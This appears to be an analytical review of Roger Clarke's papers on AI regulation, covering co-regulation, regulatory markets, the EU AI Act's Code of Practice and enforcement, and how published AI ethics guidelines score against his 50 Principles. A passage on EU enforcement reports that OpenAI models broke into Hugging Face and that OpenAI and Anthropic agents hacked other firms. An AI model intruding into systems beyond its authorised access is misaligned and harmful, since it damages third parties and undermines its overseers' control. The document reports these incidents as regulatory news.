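Clarke treats laws of robotics as a kind of infrastructural regulation and calls them futile, citing his study of Asimov. He argues that nobody can program values into an artefact, or make it reflect the different values of different stakeholders or settle conflicts between them. Better training does not remove the last two difficulties, because someone still has to decide whose values count. But much infrastructural regulation needs no theory of values. For example, a drone can use a map and a position sensor to stay out of an airport's airspace. Collision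 detection and a backup communication channel are just as simple in principle, but Clarke finds that manufacturers had left them out of even moderately expensive drones.

Clarke's case against self-regulation is mostly about incentives. Directors must put the company first, so a voluntary code rarely burdens the company much. In an industry scheme, the worst firms ignore the code, and the responsible ones lose business to them and gradually give up. The code then serves as "camouflage" and helps to hold off real regulation. Clarke also says that AI has no strong industry structure, since many of the firms are small, unstable and short-lived. This is in some tension with his worry about domination by a few powerful players. It also describes the developers of the most advanced models poorly, because large companies such as OpenAI and Google could easily form a strong association, though the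 people affected might not have enough power to make that association protect them.

Meta-regulation adds a law but leaves the industry to write the rules. Under Australia's Privacy Act, for example, media organisations are exempt from the general data protection rules if they publicly commit to published privacy standards. The Act includes no controls on those standards, which Clarke calls "vacuous and unenforced".

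Formal law has sanctions, but lobbyists influence it behind the scenes and parliaments are slow to revise it. Clarke saw "minimal chances of coherent discussions about AI taking place in parliaments". He expected attempts at legislation either to fail or to produce onerous and ineffective statutes. The EU has since passed its AI Act, so only the second prediction could still apply there.

### The five elements of co-regulation

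Clarke would probably set up separate schemes for different technologies, starting with robots in public spaces and with machine learning. The statute would contain at least five elements.

1. **Delegated authority.** An independent commission or a minister approves Codes that meet the statute's requirements and embody its principles. Negotiated Codes take priority, but the authority can impose a Code if negotiations fail.
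2. **Code institutions.** One or more bodies turn the principles into detailed obligations. They must get the active involvement and agreement of all stakeholders, especially the people the scheme is meant to protect.
3. **Resources for writing Codes.** The negotiating bodies receive support for their work.
4. **Enforcement mechanisms.** Regulators have the powers and resources to supervise compliance, investigate complaints, open inquiries on their own initiative, impose penalties and prosecute.
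5. **A duty to enforce.** Regulators are obliged to use those powers.

Clarke offers his 50 Principles as a template for what the Codes must contain. If a parliament used this scheme for automated lending, the statute might require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. Lenders, consumer groups and the regulator would then negotiate what counts as a reason and how soon an applicant must receive it. If the lenders stalled, the minister could impose a Code, and a lender that broke it would face a penalty.

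### Whether lobbying defeats co-regulation too

Clarke concedes that effective co-regulation is hard to find. The process usually excludes or stifles weaker stakeholders, and regulators often fail to enforce the result. He cites Australia, where the communications regulator administers supposedly enforceable codes for broadcasting and telecommunications, and the prudential regulator does the same for banking. Clarke thinks these codes help business and government and provide "a veneer of regulation", but do not control the behaviour the public objects to.

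The shortage of good examples of co-regulation weakens Clarke's argument for it, because he counts the same shortage against meta-regulation. He excuses it in co-regulation, which he says at least has the scope to work if the design includes every key feature. His preference rests on how a complete scheme should work, with no example of one that did.

Lobbying is a bigger problem. Clarke distrusts formal law because powerful interests shape it, but co-regulation also begins with a statute. The same interests can lobby parliament over the principles, outspend everyone else in the negotiations, and then press the regulator to enforce the rules leniently.

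Clarke replies that effective regulation depends on several conditions. A determined minister or a coalition of interests has to start the process. A highly representative forum must negotiate a workable design. Governments and parliaments must stay committed and resist vested interests, and the regulator needs powers, money and political support. He also argues that responsible companies gain from regulation, because a scandal at one reckless firm damages the whole sector.

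Formal law would also work under these conditions. A parliament that resists vested interests and funds its regulator can pass a good statute without a negotiated Code. Co-regulation has other advantages, since experts and affected groups can work out details that legislators would get wrong and can revise a Code without a new statute. The reserve power also makes stalling riskier for an industry, provided the minister is willing to use it. Co-regulation is therefore better than formal law at handling complexity, but Clarke does not show that it is better at resisting capture.

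### Private regulators and private governance

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose instead that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Every car company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which might use machine learning to search the cars' data for dangerous behaviour. Companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would audit the results and could revoke licences, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency.

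The proposal addresses a weakness in Clarke's scheme, which depends on public agencies that understand the technology. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough engineers or invent the necessary tools, and expect a market to attract the investment needed. They also think a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies.

But the regulated company chooses and pays its regulator, which gives the regulator a reason to help it cheat. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two failures of oversight, by the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and by the US aviation regulator, which supervised Boeing, before the 737 MAX crashes. They also accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Both had ties to companies that such a scheme would regulate, Hadfield as a senior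 policy adviser to OpenAI and Clark as a founder of Anthropic.

Clarke's proposal and regulatory markets suit different harms. A government can count accidents, so it can check whether a private regulator is keeping them down. An unfair refusal of credit is harder to measure, and people may disagree about what made it unfair. Clarke's proposal lets the people affected take part in that debate, whereas under regulatory markets they depend on the government to set the right target.

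Hemphill and Longstreet would rely more on industry. They argue that technology changes faster than legislation and that industries know their own best practices. They want the US Congress to endorse a set of AI principles and give industry standards bodies and other stakeholders seats on a national committee. Existing laws would deal with harm after it occurs. They call this approach meta-regulation, a term they use more broadly than Clarke does.

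Hemphill and Longstreet's model is FINRA, the body that oversees American securities brokers. It is funded by membership fees and fines, and its board includes both industry and public members. FINRA may be the kind of positive example that Clarke found scarce, although Hemphill and Longstreet report criticism of its transparency and arbitration. The government authorises FINRA to audit and punish firms, but the company principles that Hemphill and Longstreet want to build on carry no such powers, and they admit that voluntary rules generally lack effective enforcement.

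### The five elements and the EU's Code of Practice

Australia entered 2026 without a general AI statute because its government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws. The EU offers a closer comparison. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and a Code of Practice explains how to comply. The law firm Covington describes the Code's three chapters in *AI Office publishes final version of the code of practice* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models that pose systemic risks. The Code therefore covers a much narrower group than Clarke had in mind, excluding, for example, a bank that only uses a general-purpose model.

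The Act partly matches Clarke's first element, delegated authority. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. As passed in 2024, Article 56 of the Act also let the Commission set common rules itself if no code was ready by August 2025 or if its AI Office found the code inadequate. But signing is voluntary. A provider that refuses must still obey the Act but has no obligations under the Code, whereas Clarke's Codes would be enforceable in themselves.

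The EU process also differs from Clarke's second element because it did not require stakeholders to agree. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office's criteria for choosing the experts who led the drafting included having no financial interests, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model providers, other companies, rights holders, academics and civil society groups could comment. This stopped the industry from writing its own rules but gave the public's representatives no veto.

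Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said when the Code was published that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". The privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes her in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Her statement is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because she was urging model providers to sign.

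For Clarke's third element, resources, the European Commission organised four working groups and their meetings. It explained that participants could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. A company with full-time policy staff can meet that deadline more easily than a small charity can. Hadfield and Clark describe the same imbalance in the bodies that write technical standards.

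The EU comes closest to Clarke's design in enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

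Under the EU AI Act, a usee, in Clarke's term, has a clearer route for complaining about a chatbot than about the model behind it. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), anyone can report a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and people who work with providers can report violations securely, but the dedicated channel for complaints about the underlying models is for companies that build on them. Staffing also limits enforcement, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

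The fifth element, a duty to enforce, is the hardest to find in the EU scheme because the Commission can decide when to use its powers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

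*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A duty to enforce might have made the Commission act faster, but it would not have settled the lawyers' dispute.

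## How published guidelines score, and how others have used the papers

Clarke also uses the 50 Principles to show what published statements on responsible AI leave out. Companies, governments and campaign groups were issuing many such statements by 2019. He first compared the Principles with the 30 documents from which he had built them, and later with texts he had not used.

### Thirty documents, one list

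Clarke began with themes drawn from his threats paper and earlier reading on ethics in computing. He then searched for existing sets of principles, broke each set into separate propositions and assigned each proposition to a theme. If a proposition did not fit, he changed the themes or the wording. He stopped at 30 documents because the last ones added little.

Eight of the 30 documents concern ethics and technology in general, and 22 concern AI. Eleven come from the United States, nine from Europe and six from the Asia-Pacific region, and four are global. All are in English. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reprints extracts from the 22 AI documents and scores each one.

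Some of Clarke's choices of documents are surprising. He included the extended laws of robotics from his own Asimov study and classed them as the work of a non-governmental organisation. One of the eight general documents, which he collected separately, is a blog's mock-up of the robot ethics charter that South Korea's 2008 statute had promised. The only human rights treaty he included is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He left out the treaties on social and economic rights, children and disabled people.

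Clarke also left out some ideas that the documents contained. In a supporting note, Clarke (2019) explains that he saw no way to put some into practice and that others were outside his scope. He considered "human dignity" and "justice" too vague until somebody breaks them into more specific concepts. This is reasonable for a list of instructions, and his principles on discrimination and redress cover part of what "justice" means.

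The list also omits some specific proposals. *Responsible AI Technologies, Artefacts, Systems and Applications* (Clarke, 2019) traces each principle to its sources, but it does not credit a European Parliament committee's proposal that robots should be able to undo their actions. It also does not credit two bans proposed by The Public Voice, a civil-society project, on secret profiling and on governments giving their citizens a general-purpose score. Two of the source documents contain the precautionary principle, which Clarke relies on in his regulation paper, but it is not one of the 50 principles. Clarke calls the list a "super-set", which is too strong given these omissions.

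Clarke added one principle that he found in none of the documents. This was principle 1.3, on showing that the promised benefits are achievable, which he included as a logical prerequisite.

### The scores

Clarke gives a document one point for each principle that is "in some way evident" in it, so a partial or weakly worded mention counts as much as a firm commitment. Even so, the documents average only 10.4 points out of 50.

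| Publisher | Documents | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governmental organisations | 9 | Australian government's proposed framework | 13 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 6 | The Public Voice | 14 |
| Academics | 4 | Gary Marx's questions about surveillance | 20 |
| Companies and industry associations | 7 | Google | 7 |
| Joint associations | 2 | Future of Life Institute | 11 |
| Professional associations | 2 | Association for Computing Machinery | 5 |

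Three documents score far above the rest. One is a set of 29 questions that the sociologist Marx published in 1998 for judging whether a surveillance technique is ethical. The other two are the draft (2018) and final (2019) versions of the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Clarke reports scores of 46, 58 and 74 per cent for the three, but his cross-references support 20, 28 and 37 points out of 50, or 40, 56 and 74 per cent. The remaining 27 documents average 17 per cent.

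The documents agree on little in detail. Physical health and safety appears in 24 of them, according to the cross-references. Clarke found effective remedies in 14 and impact assessment in 11. Only three include human review before an organisation acts on a decision, a step that Robodebt's designers removed to save money. The three are Marx's questions, The Public Voice's guidelines and the Commission's final text.

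Clarke (2020), in *Do Ethical Guidelines have a Role to Play in Relation to Data Analytics*, compared the scores by type of publisher. He assumed that governments, non-governmental organisations and academics lean towards formal regulation, while companies and associations (industry, joint and professional) lean towards self-regulation. The 19 documents in the public-interest group averaged 12.8 points, and the 11 in the industry group averaged 6.4.

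The three highest scorers are all in the public-interest group. Without them, the group's average falls to about 9.9, and its lead over the industry group shrinks from 6.4 points to about 3.5. This test is harsh because it removes the best documents from only one side. The median is a fairer check because a few extreme scores can't distort it. Clarke's published scores and cross-references give a median of 11 for the public-interest group and 6 for the industry group. He also counted the Commission's draft and final guidelines separately, although he normally used only the latest version of a document. Dropping the draft lowers the public-interest average to 12.0, which still leaves a large gap.

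The 2019 paper gives slightly different averages of 23 per cent for academics and for non-governmental organisations, and 25 per cent for governments. These give a combined average of about 12 points, compared with 12.8 in 2020. A recount from the published scores and cross-references gives about 12.9 for the public-interest group and 6.6 for the industry group, so the 2020 figures are close to the underlying data.

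Clarke also credits 12 of the 19 public-interest documents with something on complaints, appeals or redress, but only two of the 11 industry documents. Such provisions would matter to someone whom a system has wrongly refused a loan. The type of publisher is still a poor guide to any single document's score. Sony's document scored 11, while the principles from a UK House of Lords committee scored 5, the same as Microsoft's principles and Asimov's laws.

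### How reliable the scoring is

Clarke reports no second scorer, and he concedes that there is "ample scope for debate about the scoring method". He argues that his generous rule errs in the documents' favour, but he did not apply it evenly. In 2018, Google promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" and said it would give people an opportunity for notice and consent in the use of their data, but in his cross-references Clarke gives it no points for explanations (6.3), remedies (9.2) or personal data protection (3.3). He gave Microsoft the point for data protection for one sentence saying that AI systems should be secure and respect privacy.

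Three more points would raise Google's score from 7 to 10. This would barely change the industry average, but it is a large correction for one company. A second scorer would probably have caught the error.

Clarke also scored some documents from summaries. He used a newspaper report for the British Standards Institute's guide to robot ethics and a World Economic Forum article for the House of Lords principles. The documents' scores of 6 and 5 may partly reflect what the journalists left out.

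Longer documents also have an advantage. Microsoft earned its 5 points with six principles of one sentence each, whereas Clarke drew on about 15 pages of the Commission's final guidelines. He infers that Microsoft, IBM, Google and Sony "actively chose to fail", because they could have read other organisations' guidelines before publishing their own. But the scores don't show whether a company was indifferent or wanted a short public statement and kept its detailed rules elsewhere.

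Every principle carries the same weight, although some overlap. Principles 7.4 and 8.2 both require protection against improper access to data, so a set of guidelines can score two points for a single promise about data security, but it scores only one for promising human review before a decision takes effect.

The biggest problem is that the scoring is circular. A list merged from 30 documents will almost certainly cover more than any one of them, and each document scores points for whatever it contributed. The Commission's final guidelines, for example, are the only source of principle 2.2, on not designing AI to replace people. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the documents compare with one another. Low scores do not show that each publisher missed an established standard, because no such standard existed until Clarke assembled it.

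Clarke goes further and concludes that guidelines from organisations that favour self-regulation are "of no value at all" to the people AI harms. Coverage alone cannot establish that, because a short code that a company enforces may protect people better than a long one that it ignores. Clarke himself writes that guidelines achieve nothing unless organisations apply them.

### Scoring the OECD

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, too late for Clarke to use them as a source. That makes them a better test of his list, although he both wrote the list and did the scoring. In a mailing-list post that Jevan (2019) quoted in a reply, Clarke said he had expected a score of 50 to 70 per cent. Clarke (2019) checked the text clause by clause and found 20 of the 50 Principles, or 40 per cent.

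In one clause, the OECD asks those who develop or operate AI to "implement mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination". These should suit the context and be consistent with the state of the art. Clarke gave this clause one point under 4.4, on safeguards, and another under 3.5, on human review before action.

He then explained why the clause falls short of 3.5, although the OECD still gets the full point. An organisation must have the capacity for human review but has no duty to carry one out. The words "such as" arguably make even that capacity only a suggestion, and the reference to the state of the art excuses an organisation whose technology is not good enough. A welfare agency could comply by appointing a reviewer who never looks at a file.

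Clarke noted shortcomings of this kind in five of the 20 matches. A strict scorer who rejected all five would give the OECD 15 points, but a more generous one might give it more than 20. The OECD got a point under 5.4 for mentioning privacy, but its call to respect freedom, human rights and democratic values got none under 5.5, which covers freedom of opinion and assembly.

Thirty principles were missing, including consultation with stakeholders (1.6) and making the responsible organisation easy to find (9.1). Clarke called the score of 40 per cent "highly inadequate", though it is almost twice the average for his 30 sources and equal to Marx's score, and only the Commission's two documents did better. He added that it could also be seen as a fair achievement for an organisation that has always put economic development first, and that the United States had at least signed up.

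The score applies only to the 2019 text. The OECD updated its principles in 2024, and more than 47 countries now adhere to them, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international AI principles.

### Other surveys of the same documents

Clarke checked his list against *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), a comparison of AI guidelines by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, and against the documents they had analysed. He saw no need to change any theme or principle. This is mild support for the list, since he was again the only judge.

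Clarke was more critical of Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who analysed 84 documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). He says their study omits more than a dozen of his 50 Principles despite its larger sample and formal textual analysis. He counts nine missing principles on impact assessment, justification, consultation and proportionality; two on complementing humans; and five on human control.

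The difference may come partly from the level of detail. Researchers who want to know which values guidelines share will group similar statements under broad headings. Clarke kept such statements separate because he wanted instructions that an organisation could follow. If a survey of values leaves out an instruction, that is not necessarily an oversight, although a manager planning a project would find Clarke's version more useful.

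The same difference affects how much agreement a researcher finds. Clarke saw "remarkably limited consensus" in his sources. In January 2020, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reported a growing consensus around eight themes in 36 prominent documents, according to the abstract that beSpacific reproduced. Both descriptions can be true. In Clarke's cross-references, the three principles on transparency appear in six, 15 and seven documents, but 18 of the 30 documents contain at least one. Most publishers therefore agreed that transparency matters, but far fewer agreed on what an organisation must disclose.

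### From guidelines to the EU's law

The Commission's 2019 guidelines came closest to Clarke's list, but they were voluntary. When the Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, Clarke compared the proposal with the 50 Principles. In an annex to that comparison, Clarke (2021, *Would the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Deliver the Necessary Protections?*) examined the provisions for systems that the Commission did not class as high-risk. For these, the Commission and member states would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Clarke thought such codes were unlikely to have any value and called the Act's article on them "the cheapest possible form of window-dressing".

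He was particularly struck that the Commission had not pointed the writers of these codes to its own guidelines, published only two years earlier. He supposed that corporate lobbying had diluted the whole proposal, but the annex gives no direct evidence of this. The final Act does refer to the guidelines, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes. Article 95 of the Act lists the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI among the material that voluntary codes can include.

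In a May 2026 draft, *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework*, Clarke (2026) scores the finished Act on 16 criteria for an effective system of regulation instead of on his 2019 principles, which list what organisations should do. The new criteria concern whether a law is likely to make them do it. Clarke concludes that the Act's separate regimes for different categories of AI all fail.

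One of Clarke's complaints is that the people who must obey the law will struggle to understand it. He argues that the Act's definition of an AI system is loose enough to include a bakery's valuation program from 1951. The drafters said in a recital that they wanted to exclude simpler traditional software, but Clarke argues that their definition doesn't do so. Checking the Act against the 50 Principles could not have revealed this defect, because a text can mention every principle and still leave readers unsure whether it applies to them.

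Unlike the 2019 scoring, the 2026 method also gives the criteria different weights. Clarke acknowledges that the weights and scores are subjective and invites others to refine them or do their own evaluations.

### Citations and practical use

In July 2026, the Australian National University's research portal listed 83 Scopus citations for Clarke's regulation paper, about 12 a year since publication. That is a respectable number for a law and technology article, but it does not show how many of the citing works build on the argument and how many only mention it in passing.

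Clarke's own later work relies more on the principles and regulation papers than on the threats paper. His 2020 follow-up takes its list and data from the principles paper, and its recommended alternative to self-regulation from the regulation paper. His 2026 draft cites the threats paper in a single sentence, as an analysis of the risks inherent in AI.

Official bodies have reason to prefer other texts to Clarke's. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's list of examples omits his principles but includes the OECD's principles, the European Commission's guidelines, and frameworks from Canada, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere. The omission is weak evidence of their quality either way, because nearly everything on the list comes from a government or an international organisation. But the list includes the OECD's text despite its score of 40 per cent, which suggests that official backing can matter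 more than coverage.

In 2020, Clarke asked whether people could understand and use the 50 Principles, and whether the principles would achieve their purpose. He thought the best way to find out would be to study real projects, or to work inside them while they were under way. He expected this to be expensive and willing partners to be scarce. Organisations hide projects that fail, may be close to breaking the law or might provoke opposition, and some use commercial secrecy as a pretext.

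Clarke suggested short, realistic invented cases as a cheaper complement. These can reveal instructions that nobody understands or that conflict with each other, but not whether a manager under deadline and budget pressure would follow them.
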